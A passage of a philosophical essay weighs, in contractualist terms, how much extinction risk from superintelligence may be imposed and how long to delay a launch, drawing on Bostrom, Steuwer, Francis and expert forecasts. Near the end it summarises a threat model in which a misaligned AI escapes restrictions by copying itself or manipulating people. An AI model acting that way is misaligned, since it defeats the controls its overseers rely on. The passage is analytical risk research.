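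Bostrom then adds three complications. First, people may care less about years in the distant future, so he discounts each year by 3% relative to the one before. Second, life after a successful launch may be better as well as longer. Third, people dislike gambling with their lives, and few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them, so he makes each extra year worth less than the last. The table applies his formulas to the same 50% starting risk, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

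| Assumption | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 3% yearly discount | 15.3 years | 23% |
| Life after launch twice as good | 5.7 years | 37% |
| Moderate risk aversion | About 9 years | 31% |

Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. The prospect of a better life shortens it because people want that life sooner. The wait is longest when the starting risk is high and safety research moves at a moderate speed. If research is very fast, the risk is soon low and there is no need to wait long, while if it is very slow, waiting achieves little.

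Bostrom expects research to be fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because they can then study the actual system and use it to help. He expects progress to slow once they have solved the easier problems. He therefore favours reaching that capability quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Ideally, the pause would end early if the system kept passing safety tests and last longer if it failed them. This plan works only if developers will stop when a test goes badly. Bostrom also says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

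### From average life expectancy to complaints

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive and judges a launch by their prospects beforehand. An ex ante contractualist could do the same, but would have to consider each person's prospects separately. Bostrom does not argue as a contractualist, and he averages the prospects across the population.

Suppose the risk is 30% and success would add 20 years to everyone's life. Maya is a student with 60 years left, and Ruth is a pensioner with nine.

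| Person | Years left without AI | Expected years if AI is launched | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 60 | 70% of 80 = 56 | Loses 4 |
| Average person | 40 | 70% of 60 = 42 | Gains 2 |
| Ruth | 9 | 70% of 29 = 20.3 | Gains 11.3 |

Anyone with more than about 47 years left loses expected years of life if the launch goes ahead. Maya has a complaint of 4 years against launching, and Ruth has a larger complaint of 11.3 years against never launching, so the ex ante contractualist launches. The contractualist would still launch if Ruth were the only old person in the world and everyone else were like Maya, even though billions of people would each lose four expected years so that one person could gain eleven. If the risk were 40%, Maya would lose 12 years and Ruth would gain only 8.4, so the contractualist would not launch.

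A contractualist might give extra weight to whoever is worse off, but it is unclear whether that is Ruth or Maya. Ruth has fewer years left, but she has already had a long life. Bostrom considers several ways of measuring who is worse off and concludes that giving them priority generally favours an earlier launch. He rejects the idea that people have a weaker claim just because they have already lived longer. In his example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30, but there is one dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. Their claims to it seem about equally strong, although one has lived twice as long.

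He thinks it more plausible to compare people's total lifespans, which he measures by how long they would live without superintelligence. But if the launch goes wrong, Maya will die at about 20 and Ruth at about 80. By the same standard, Maya could claim priority because she is the one who might have a very short life.

### Launching now or a year later

If success brings 1,400 years of life, Maya and Ruth each gain over 900 years in expectation from a launch at 30% risk, so they agree that it is better than no launch. But they disagree about when it should happen. Suppose Maya has a 0.1% chance of dying in the coming year, Ruth has a 5% chance, and Victor has a disease that will certainly kill him within the year. The table shows each person's expected years of life if the launch happens now, or in a year, after the risk has fallen a little or somewhat more.

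| Person | Launch now, at 30% risk | Launch in a year, at 28.5% | Launch in a year, at 27% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 980 | 1,001 | 1,022 |
| Ruth | 980 | 952 | 972 |
| Victor | 980 | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |

If we leave Victor out, whose complaint is stronger depends on how much safer AI becomes during the year. With the smaller improvement, Ruth's is stronger, because she loses 28 years by waiting and Maya loses 21 by not waiting. With the larger improvement, Maya's is stronger, because she loses 42 years by not waiting and Ruth loses only 8 by waiting.

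Victor's complaint against waiting is 979 years, far stronger than either. He would have the strongest complaint even if a year's delay eliminated the danger. That delay would be worth about 420 years to Maya, 30% of 1,400, while he would lose a 70% chance of 1,400 years. If success gives everyone the same long life, someone in Victor's position has the strongest complaint whenever the present risk is below one half. Strict pairwise comparison therefore favors less delay than Bostrom's approach, which uses averages and so gives little influence to the few people who are about to die. It is hard to believe that everyone on Earth should face a 30% chance of death when waiting a year would eliminate it.

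A contractualist can avoid this conclusion in some cases. Launching superintelligence would not cure Victor immediately. Bostrom points out, when discussing less advanced AI, that new treatments have to go through trials and take time to reach people. If Victor had only a 2% chance of living long enough to get the treatment, his complaint would fall to about 20 years, slightly less than Maya's in the slow case. The answer also changes if success adds only 20 years to each life. Maya, who stands to lose 80 years, then gains about 24 from removing the 30% risk, while Victor loses 14 from the delay. But if the treatments arrive quickly and the lives are very long, the contractualist has to let Victor's complaint determine the choice for everyone or consider something besides the strongest complaint.

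### Whether a delay would become permanent

Many people who oppose the race to build superintelligence want to delay it rather than give up superintelligence for good. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban of unlimited duration, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. People can object to a delay only because of what they would lose by waiting, which may be very little for someone like Maya.

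The usual reply is that a pause might never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on investment momentum that would be hard to restart, so after a pause AI would advance only through the slow general improvement of computer chips. This is a reason to expect a long delay, but not a permanent one, since better chips would presumably make superintelligence easier to build eventually. Bostrom describes another way a pause could go on indefinitely. Each time the agreed end date arrives, the people in charge may decide to wait a little longer, especially if they are neither very old nor very ill.

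Suppose a ten-year pause would cut the risk of extinction from 30% to 10%, and success would still bring 1,400 years of life. If the pause is sure to end, Maya's life expectancy is about 1,257 years, compared with 980 if AI is launched now. If the pause never ends, she has only her ordinary 60 years. The pause is better for her as long as the chance that it becomes permanent is below 23%. Ruth has reason to object even to a pause that is sure to end, because she will probably die during it.

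Bostrom also lists ways a pause could make AI more dangerous. It might push the work into military programmes or towards less careful developers. It could also let computing power build up, so that progress would be more sudden when the pause ended. He is least worried about a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he thinks such leads are currently only a few months long.

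People might also live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines learning that medicine will slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for AI to become safe, since people would be no more likely to die in that time than they now are in ten years. He treats this as a variation on his model and does not estimate how likely it is, but for a contractualist it is one of the main alternatives. A rule that allowed AI for medical research but not superintelligence might give Ruth and Victor part of what they need, and to that extent weaken their complaints against waiting.

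### What a longer or richer life is worth

Bostrom's calculations assume that people value their lives mainly by length and quality. Häggström doubts this in *Full speed ahead!*. If someone asked ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he thinks most would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would think the question was mad. He considers it a kind of paternalism to push ahead anyway on the grounds that people are confused about what they really want.

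Scanlon's contractualism asks what people have reason to want, so their answers to a strange question do not settle the matter. People also accept about a 2% lifetime risk from traffic, so it would be odd for them to refuse a 1% risk no matter how large the benefit. But Häggström's objection does raise doubt about the size of the benefit. In the simple choice between now and never, Bostrom's allowance for risk aversion lowers the limit only from 97% to 93%. He bases that allowance on health research into how people value additional years of life, but nobody knows from experience what the nine-hundredth year of a life would be worth.

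If people placed no value on years beyond the next hundred, Maya's limit would be 40%, because she already expects to live 60 of those hundred years, and Ruth's would be 91%. Bostrom discusses a stricter version, in which a life is more or less complete at about 70, and argues that its supporters mistake the hardships of old age for a feature of long life itself. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most a month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but little evidence about whether they would want another thousand years.

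The same question arises about wealth. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a planner who can either build AI that does all human work or never build it. Consumption grows by 1.75% a year without this AI and by 30% a year with it, unless the AI kills everyone at the start. The planner discounts the future at 3% a year. The risk the planner will accept depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

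| Relative risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

When this number is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, so well-being has no upper limit. When it is above 1, well-being has an upper limit, and people already near it gain little from even enormous wealth. At 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner regard as realistic, AI would raise total well-being by only about 0.28%, so a risk of extinction larger than that is not worth taking.

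That figure also depends on how near the ceiling people are today. In the model, a person would die if their consumption fell below 1, and the published results fit a present level of about 47,000, which seems far too high. If people now consumed 100 times the subsistence level, the acceptable risk at 1.5 would be about 6%. For someone living on only five times that level, it would be about 29%, provided they shared fully in the growth. A contractualist would have to consider that poor person separately, whereas the planner considers only a single average consumer. Bostrom similarly says that people whose lives are going badly should want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable.

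Growiec and Prettner leave out longer lives from their main calculations, which partly explains why their limits on acceptable risk are so much lower than Bostrom's. They acknowledge that the risk would be easier to justify if AI also cut death rates. Like Bostrom's simplest model, theirs compares building AI with never building it, so a planner who could wait for AI to become safer might refuse a risk that the planner in their model would accept.

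### Harming people and asking them first

Launching a system that kills Maya would harm her, while failing to launch it would leave Ruth to die of natural causes. Contractualists who think harming is worse than failing to help can give more weight to the years a launch might take away. In the case with a 30% risk and a 20-year gain, Maya has an expected loss of 18 years from being killed and an expected gain of 14. If years lost this way count one and a half times as much as years gained, her complaint against launching rises from 4 years to 13. Ruth's complaint against not launching falls from 11.3 to about 10, because the launch might kill her too. This fairly modest weighting therefore reverses the result, making Maya's complaint the stronger one. The same weighting has almost no effect if success brings 1,400 years, because even Maya's expected gain is then over 900.

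In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker replies to the objection about harm that people raise one another's risk of death all the time, for example by driving to work or passing on the flu. He is right that raising someone's risk of death is not always wrong, but his examples do not show that harms and missed benefits count equally. One drive to work also adds far less to anyone's risk than the launches Bostrom considers.

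A surgeon also imposes a large risk, but the patient stands to benefit from the operation and has agreed to it. If AI gave everyone 1,400 years, each person would at least stand to benefit, although Maya would not if it added only 20. Häggström criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He thinks developers should have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population, though he does not ask for each person to have a veto. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads to decide in practice, which is a concern because these people's careers suggest that they are unusually willing to take risks.

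The surgery comparison also fits Ruth's situation better than Maya's. Bostrom's heart patient has months to live, but someone with 60 years left would probably wait for a safer operation. In a hospital, both patients could have what they wanted, because operating on one today does not require operating on the other.

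## How rival contractualist views judge a risk that everyone shares

Under strict pairwise comparison, one dying patient like Victor can oblige everyone else to run a 30% risk of death. Many people will want a different version of contractualism for that reason alone. The obvious candidate is the ex post view, which gives unidentified victims more weight than the ex ante view does. But it protects people no better from a danger that will kill either everyone or nobody, and sometimes it protects them less.

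### From one victim to forty million

Steuwer arranges Wheel, Guns and Gas in a sequence that begins with a fourth case, Dust. The choice is again between saving Bob Johnson's leg in Florida and protecting 40 million Californians from a danger. In Dust, the danger is a cloud that will kill the one Californian with a particular gene, and nobody knows who that is. As in the other cases, each resident has a one-in-40-million chance of dying, as far as anyone can tell, and the expected number of deaths is one.

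An ex post contractualist gives the victim in Dust a complaint of full strength, as in Wheel, and it outweighs Bob's. Guns is harder, because all the guns might fail to fire. With n people who each have a separate risk of 1/n, the chance that at least one dies is:

1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

Some ex post contractualists would give the victim a full complaint only when somebody is certain to be harmed. Steuwer's counterexample is a coin toss that harms one person if it lands heads and another if it lands tails. The coin could also land on its edge and harm nobody, so harm is not certain, but that remote possibility can hardly make the toss acceptable. Steuwer's ranking avoids the problem by discounting each complaint by its probability, so that the worst-off Californian in Guns has 63% of a full complaint, the second worst-off 26%, and the third 8%. Over all forty million ranks, these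 probabilities add up to one, the average number of deaths.

The chances in Gas also add up to one, but the chance at every rank is one in 40 million. The ex post complaints are therefore the same as the ex ante ones, and far weaker than Bob's.

According to Steuwer, this puts ex post contractualists in a difficult position. Many of them want to treat two choices alike if the average number of deaths is the same, because a death is just as bad for the person who dies however many others die too. Steuwer calls this principle Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss. Anyone who accepts it has to object to Gas as strongly as to Wheel, but the only complaints in Gas are forty million tiny ones. These could outweigh Bob's complaint about his leg only if we added them up, and if we may do that, it is hard to see why we may not also add up the annoyance of the football viewers in the Transmitter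 Room.

### Extinction compared with pollution

Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, compares two simpler cases. You can lower the chance that a ship carrying a thousand people will sink by 0.1 percentage points, or you can give a thousand sick people a medicine that lowers each one's separate risk of death by the same amount. Both save one person on average, but the medicine has a better than 60% chance of saving somebody, while helping the ship has a 0.1% chance of saving anybody. Moreno argues that the risk of extinction, including extinction from AI, is like the risk to the ship, and that the ex post view converges with the ex ante view for such risks. The argument is mainly about people in the far future, but it works equally well for people alive today.

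The two views can then rank dangers in opposite orders. Suppose a factory's smoke is certain to kill exactly one of the world's 8 billion people, and an AI project has a one-in-a-million chance of killing them all. The project would kill 8,000 people on average. On the ex ante view, each person's complaint against the project is 8,000 times as strong as their complaint against the factory. On the ex post view, whoever dies from the smoke has a full complaint against the factory, while nobody's complaint against the project is more than a millionth as strong. Someone who adopts the ex post view because they want large numbers of deaths to count will therefore object a million times more strongly to the factory than to the project.

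Raising the probability of extinction narrows the gap but doesn't reverse the order. At 5%, the strongest complaint against the AI project is still only a twentieth as strong as the factory victim's. But it is serious, and just as strong as it is ex ante. The case against imposing a 5% risk on everybody for the sake of income and convenience therefore doesn't depend on accepting the ex ante view.

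The ex post view makes more difference to the complaints against stopping AI, because the people whom AI might save are often statistical victims. Suppose a project would produce a cure that saves exactly one person, whom nobody can yet identify, unless the project kills everyone first. Ex ante, the cure gives each person a one-in-8-billion chance of being saved, and almost any risk of extinction outweighs that. Ex post, whoever would die of the disease has a complaint against cancelling the project. If p is the probability of extinction and L is the loss involved in a death, the complaints are:

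against cancelling = (1 − p) × L

against going ahead = p × L

The complaint against cancelling is stronger than the complaint against going ahead whenever the risk is below 50%. An ex post contractualist who compares complaints one against one would therefore risk everyone's life to save one stranger who, unlike Victor, is not a known person. Even if imposed harms counted ten times as much as missed benefits, this view would still allow a risk of up to about 9%.

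In real cases, the risks to different people are also less closely correlated than in Gas. A project with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction might have a 10% chance of causing an accident that kills one person. Ex post, the complaint based on the accident is 100,000 times as strong as the one based on extinction. An ex post contractualist might well stop such a project because of the possible accident rather than the risk of extinction.

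### Ex post views that count deaths in full

The agreement about Gas depends on discounting an ex post complaint by the chance that the outcome never happens. Zameska says ex post contractualism allows no such discount, so a person who faces a one-in-six chance of being shot can object simply that they will die. Zameska, too, rejects treating equal statistical losses equally, but for a reason unrelated to Gas. In the choice between the revolver and the box, the average number of deaths is the same either way, but destroying the box is justifiable whether or not anyone is inside, while firing the gun is unjustifiable if the box is empty.

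This gives priority to people who certainly exist. Zameska accepts that it would sometimes mean destroying a box with a one-in-six chance of holding a hundred people, and admits that some readers may take this as an argument against contractualism. People now alive would therefore have priority over people who may never be born. But if their complaints against dying are never discounted, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction gives each of them as strong a complaint as certain death would. A pedestrian would have an equally strong complaint against every passing car. Zameska suggests discounting for the chance that the box is empty, but that would not help here, because the pedestrian is certainly in the street. An ex post view that permits driving must also discount unlikely outcomes, and it will then agree with the ex ante view about Gas.

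Suikkanen tries to combine the two views. If someone plays Russian roulette with your life, they wrong you by putting you at risk even if the gun doesn't fire, and they wrong you in a second way if it does. Suikkanen therefore lets each person object both to the harm they suffer and to having lived under the risk of it. These two objections can legitimately be added together because they belong to one person.

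This is supposed to let an ex post contractualist choose Vaccine 2 in Frick's example, where about a thousand of the million children die but the rest escape a paralysed leg. On the scale used earlier, death is a loss of 10 and the paralysed leg a loss of 2. Suppose we measure a risk by its probability times the loss, and let k be the weight of living under a risk compared with suffering the harm itself. The strongest objections are then:

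Vaccine 1 = 2 + 2k

Vaccine 2 = 10 + 0.01k

Vaccine 2 wins only if k is more than about 4. Being at risk of a harm would then have to count about four times as much as suffering it, which is hard to believe. Suikkanen says that in the roulette case the objection to the risk may be much weaker than the objection to the death. Suikkanen doesn't fix the weight, and points out that different weights will fit different convictions about when to favour the larger group. The view is therefore flexible, but gives little guidance to someone who is unsure what to do.

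Suikkanen's view explains why people who survived a reckless AI project could still complain about it, but it is less clear how to apply the view before anyone knows whether they will survive. With Vaccine 2, we can be practically certain that some children will die, so we can count their deaths in full, whereas an AI project may kill nobody. If we still count the possible deaths in full, we get the pedestrian's veto again. If we discount them, each person's objection to the project becomes (1 + k) × p × L. By the same method, a certain loss of size B from stopping the project would count as (1 + k) × B. The weight k cancels out, so we compare p × L with B, as an ex ante contractualist would.

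### Discounting by chance and discounting by ignorance

Steuwer keeps the ex ante view but changes which probabilities it uses. Frick discounts a complaint if nobody can reasonably find out who the victim will be, whereas Steuwer discounts it only for real chance in the world, and calls the result objective ex ante contractualism. In Dust, the person with the gene is already a particular individual, who is certain to die if the cloud reaches California. Not knowing that person's name doesn't weaken their complaint against being killed. In Wheel, nobody is certain to die until the wheel has spun. Steuwer would therefore let Bob lose his leg in Dust, but would allow the government to endanger California in Wheel.

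The table shows the strongest complaint against endangering California, as a share of a complaint against certain death.

| Case | What determines who dies | Ex ante, discounting for ignorance | Ex ante, discounting only for chance | Ex post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | A gene that one person already has | 1 in 40 million | Full | Full |
| Wheel | One random spin | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | Full |
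| Guns | A separate random process for each person | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | 63% |
| Gas | One random reaction that kills all or none | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million |

Suppose a doctor has two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric, who have different diseases, and she must give both the same treatment. She knows that any treatment will be better for one patient and worse for the other, but she doesn't know which of them has which disease. If she thinks of them by name, each has a 50% chance of either disease, so one treatment can seem best for both. Steuwer thinks she would be deceiving herself if she ignored the conflict between their interests.

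This version of the ex ante view avoids some of Rüger's counterexamples. In one, a computer failure destroys the list of children for whom a vaccine will fail. Those children are still doomed, and their complaints remain at full strength. The hostage behind ordinary glass also still has a full-strength complaint when the boxes are opaque.

Steuwer supports the distinction with a wartime story that may not be true. Pilots at an air base in the Pacific had a 25% chance of surviving their missions. The commanders could have sent half the planes out with more bombs and too little fuel to return, and spared the other pilots. This would have doubled each pilot's chance of survival to 50%, but the commanders rejected the plan. Steuwer thinks the plan would be just as bad if nobody knew which planes lacked fuel. An ordinary ex ante contractualist might have to accept it in that form, because it would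 lower every pilot's risk of death. An ex post contractualist might accept it too, because fewer pilots would die. Steuwer rejects it because half the pilots are already certain to die when the planes take off.

A drawback of Steuwer's view is that whether a vaccine is permissible can depend on the biology of its side effect. If a vaccine kills one person in a million through a random mutation, Steuwer discounts the victims' complaints. If it kills just as many through a rare gene, each victim's complaint counts in full, although parents would see the same odds in both cases. Steuwer accepts this, arguing that a person who had a good chance of escaping has less to complain about than one who never had any.

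Steuwer has a further argument against the ex post view in cases of real chance. In the example, every Californian will lose a little finger to polluted water unless it is cleaned with a chemical that gives each resident an independent one-in-40-million chance of death. If the state government decides for everyone, there is a 63% chance that somebody will die, and an ex post contractualist may have to forbid the chemical. If each county decides for itself, the risk of any death in Santa Barbara, with 450,000 people, is only about 1%, so the county may go ahead. If the other counties are about as small, the ex post view could permit every county to use the chemical while forbidding the state to do so. Each resident's situation is the same whichever government decides, so it is hard to say whom the state would wrong by using it.

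Population size doesn't matter in this way for a fully correlated risk. If one reaction would kill everyone or nobody, the probability that someone dies is the same for a county as for the whole world. All three views in the table therefore treat Gas alike, provided the reaction is a matter of chance. Whether the danger from AI is also a matter of chance is a separate question.

### Adding up small risks of death

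All three views would let the government endanger forty million people to save Bob's leg in Gas. A contractualist has to allow some adding up across people to reach a different answer. Partial aggregation, which adds up only complaints of similar enough strength, can justify a delay despite Victor's complaint. If waiting a year would eliminate a 30% risk, Victor loses about 980 expected years and billions of others each gain about 420. Steuwer finds it plausible that a complaint about a 50% chance of death is close enough in strength to one about certain death, and 420 years is not much less than half of 980. Added together, the others' complaints would easily outweigh Victor's.

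The usual forms of partial aggregation don't protect people who each face a tiny risk. In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) imagines a choice between protecting New York from a one-in-10,000 chance that all eight million people there will die and saving a hundred Texans who will otherwise certainly die. Protecting New York would save 800 people on average. On the most common ex ante and ex post views, you should save the Texans because each New Yorker's complaint is too weak to count against a Texan's, but Francis would protect New York instead.

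The argument begins with a different case, in which a lottery will select 800 of the eight million New Yorkers to die, and you can save either those 800 or one Californian, Ted. Francis thinks you should clearly save the 800. If so, each New Yorker's complaint about a one-in-10,000 risk must count for something against Ted's certain death. But whether a person's complaint counts should not depend on how many other people share it, so it would still count if only one New Yorker were at risk. It should also count when the same risk threatens everybody at once. The eight million complaints therefore count against the Texans' complaints and together outweigh them.

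A strict ex ante contractualist will reject the first step and save Ted, just as they would save Bob from the missile. For anyone who finds that answer unacceptable, the rest of the argument is hard to reject. An ex post contractualist could accept the first step but deny that a complaint must carry the same weight whether one person or millions are at risk. Francis argues against this with another lottery, in which one of a hundred million tickets will be drawn and its holder will die. If only Bill holds a ticket, you may ignore his tiny risk to prevent 99 million broken fingers, just as people may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital although every car journey puts pedestrians at some risk. If 99 million people each hold a ticket, somebody will almost certainly die, and the ex post contractualist says that the broken fingers no longer count. Francis objects that no ticket holder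 is in more danger than Bill was, so the ex post view has created a strong complaint that belongs to none of them.

Francis proposes separating three features of a complaint that contractualists usually measure together. A complaint's weight in the total is its expected loss, so a small risk of death weighs little. Whether the complaint counts at all depends on the size of the possible loss, and death is always large enough. But a complaint can stop smaller ones from counting only if its expected loss is large. A tiny risk of death therefore counts against a certain death, but it can't stop complaints about broken fingers from counting.

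This would remove the loophole for AI companies that each add only slightly to the danger. A release that raises the risk of extinction by one in 20,000 would kill 400,000 people on average. If each person's complaint is valued at $500, the complaints of everyone alive total $4 trillion, so an engineer's $10,000 bonus could not justify the release. Francis's view also gives the right answer in Tom's case, where a government would otherwise accept a 0.4% risk of human extinction because Tom faces a 1% risk of death.

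A drawback of this view is that trivial complaints can again outweigh a death. Suppose one Californian, chosen at random, will die unless you let everyone in Texas have a migraine. Each Californian's risk of death is small enough that the migraines still count against it, so with enough Texans you should prevent the migraines and let the Californian die. Francis discusses an objection from the philosopher Joe Horton, who thinks it bizarre to save a known person from death however many migraines result, but not an unknown person.

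Francis replies with the example of in-flight entertainment. Making the screens accounts for between 0.003% and 0.01% of the world economy. One estimate attributes 3.3 million deaths a year to air pollution. If making the screens causes the same share of those deaths, it kills between 100 and 330 people a year. Hardly anyone thinks that airlines must remove the screens for this reason. But if making them were sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy, many more of us would want to stop. The example shows that people react differently to known and unknown victims. It is weaker evidence that they should, since few passengers have ever thought about the pollution.

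Steuwer had already raised a different problem for views of this kind. Imagine two people are dying and you can save only one. It would be wrong to choose one of them because doing so would also spare a stranger a sore throat. But suppose saving one of them means calling an ambulance, which has a tiny chance of killing somebody on the way. If any risk of death counts, however small, you must save the other person. It seems odd that this tiny risk should determine whom you save when the sore throat may not, particularly if the stranger would prefer the risk to the sore throat.

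For AI, much depends on how large each person's risk is. If it is 5%, everyone has a complaint strong enough that it can stop small conveniences from counting, however many people would enjoy them. If it is one in a million, the conveniences count. A benefit worth $20 to each person would then outweigh the 8,000 expected deaths, and Francis's view would give the same answer as utilitarianism.

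## Whose probability estimate should count

Whether AI development is wrong under Francis's view or the five-step argument depends on how likely extinction is. Published estimates of the danger from AI range from well under 1% to over 99%, and some are for a catastrophe that most people might survive rather than for extinction. A contractualist therefore has to decide which estimate sets the strength of a person's complaint.

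### The latest estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts that a panel of AI experts made between 19 May and 10 June 2026. For each of two scenarios, the experts estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median estimates.

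| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Nearly nine in ten people could survive such a catastrophe, so these are not estimates of extinction. If the probability of the catastrophe is 5%, the average person's risk of dying in it could be between about 0.5% and 5%, depending on how many people it would kill.

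The panel's answers are still useful to a contractualist because they compare two futures, and a complaint depends on the difference between two options. The panel's estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2050 is 4 percentage points higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. If a catastrophe would kill the same share of people in either scenario, the average person's risk of death rises by between 0.4 and 4 points. However, developers do not stop in the slow scenario, and the two scenarios might differ in other ways that affect the risk.

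The newest estimates for extinction itself come from individuals. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives", Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, supported him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compares this with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%, and cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction.

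Others have given no figure. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, formerly OpenAI's head of alignment, as saying there is a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. Christiano thinks most people could die if that happened, but the risk he describes is loss of control rather than extinction.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports widely different individual estimates. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some people use "doom" to mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Hinton calls all such numbers wild guesses. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) complains that Hubinger's 10% sounds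 scientific although no data support it. The lack of data is a good reason not to treat the figure as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the risk is small, because an estimate of 0.01% would have no better data behind it.

The best-known surveys are now several years old. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, each researcher received one of three versions of a question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version was about the next hundred years. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version, but the median for extinction alone might have been lower.

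A 2022 forecasting tournament did ask about extinction alone. According to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by the end of the century was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. For a wider catastrophe, the figures were 12% and 2.1%.

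Polls of the public usually offer answers in words instead of percentages, so they produce no median probability. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults, taken on 13–15 September. Asked about the risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, 17% called it "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 poll of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity.

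### What the developer believes and what the evidence supports

One option is to use the developer's own estimate. This may appeal to people who think contractualism is mainly about respect, because knowingly running a 20% risk of killing everyone shows more disregard for people than running the same risk in the honest belief that it is negligible. But if one company puts the risk at 0.01% and another puts it at 20%, the first would be allowed to release a system that the second would not, even if the two systems were identical. Companies would then have a reason not to look for problems.

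Honest ignorance may make a company's directors less blameworthy, but it does not make the people they endanger any safer. It is also unclear whose belief would count as the company's, since Hubinger's colleagues may not share his estimate. The company's belief still matters in one way, because a company that thinks the risk is 10% cannot sincerely justify a release to anybody by quoting someone else's estimate of 0.1%.

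Frick would instead use the probability that the available evidence supports. A company then can't make taking a risk permissible by being complacent about it, as long as the evidence includes the results of the company's own tests. Otherwise the company could weaken everyone's complaints by keeping bad results secret. The evidence should also include what the company could reasonably afford to find out. Frick excused doctors from running a very expensive genetic test, but when everybody may face a risk of several percent, even very expensive tests are likely to be worthwhile.

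The evidence may not support any particular probability estimate. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) point out in *Extinction Risks from AI* that nobody should run an experiment to find out whether AI would kill everyone. Even gathering indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI, which adds to any danger there is. A developer might therefore have to impose some of the risk on people to learn how large it is, and would have to justify that to them too.

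Theory may not help much either. Kovarik and colleagues consider the hypothesis that almost any goal, if an AI system pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. The argument is that people can't specify their values perfectly, that a system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to strip resources from the environment people need to survive, and that a powerful enough system would get round any restrictions.

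A formal model for evaluating this argument cannot just give the system two actions labelled "help" and "harm", because the argument depends on such concepts being hard to define. The model must let the system dismantle almost anything, include extinction as a possible outcome, and contain some way around the restrictions, such as copying itself or manipulating people. Experts should still be able to prove which strategy is best for the system, but each of these features makes that harder. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. They conclude that the danger might be real but undetectable by current scientific methods.

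There is better evidence about existing systems. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. The evidence might therefore support a very low estimate for a single release but only a wide range for AI development as a whole.

### Experts and the people at risk

A government might prefer to use experts' estimates, since a published figure is hard for any one company to manipulate. But the estimate depends on which experts it asks. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters'. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding the risk is worth $300,000 to each person on the AI experts' estimate and $38,000 on the superforecasters'. If AI would bring each person benefits worth $100,000, the risk would be justified only on the superforecasters'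 estimate.

The median can also be low even when many experts think the risk is high. Suppose 51 experts put the risk at 0.1% and 49 put it at 30%. The median is 0.1%, but the average is nearly 15%. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, although most of the median estimates were 5%.

The survey has critics. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses it alongside effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on extinction from AI. The movement's critics say this focus distracts from present harms such as discrimination. AI Impacts defends the survey's sample, saying that the invitation did not mention risk and that 15% of the people it contacted took part. It adds that the median was also 5% among researchers who had thought little or not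 at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

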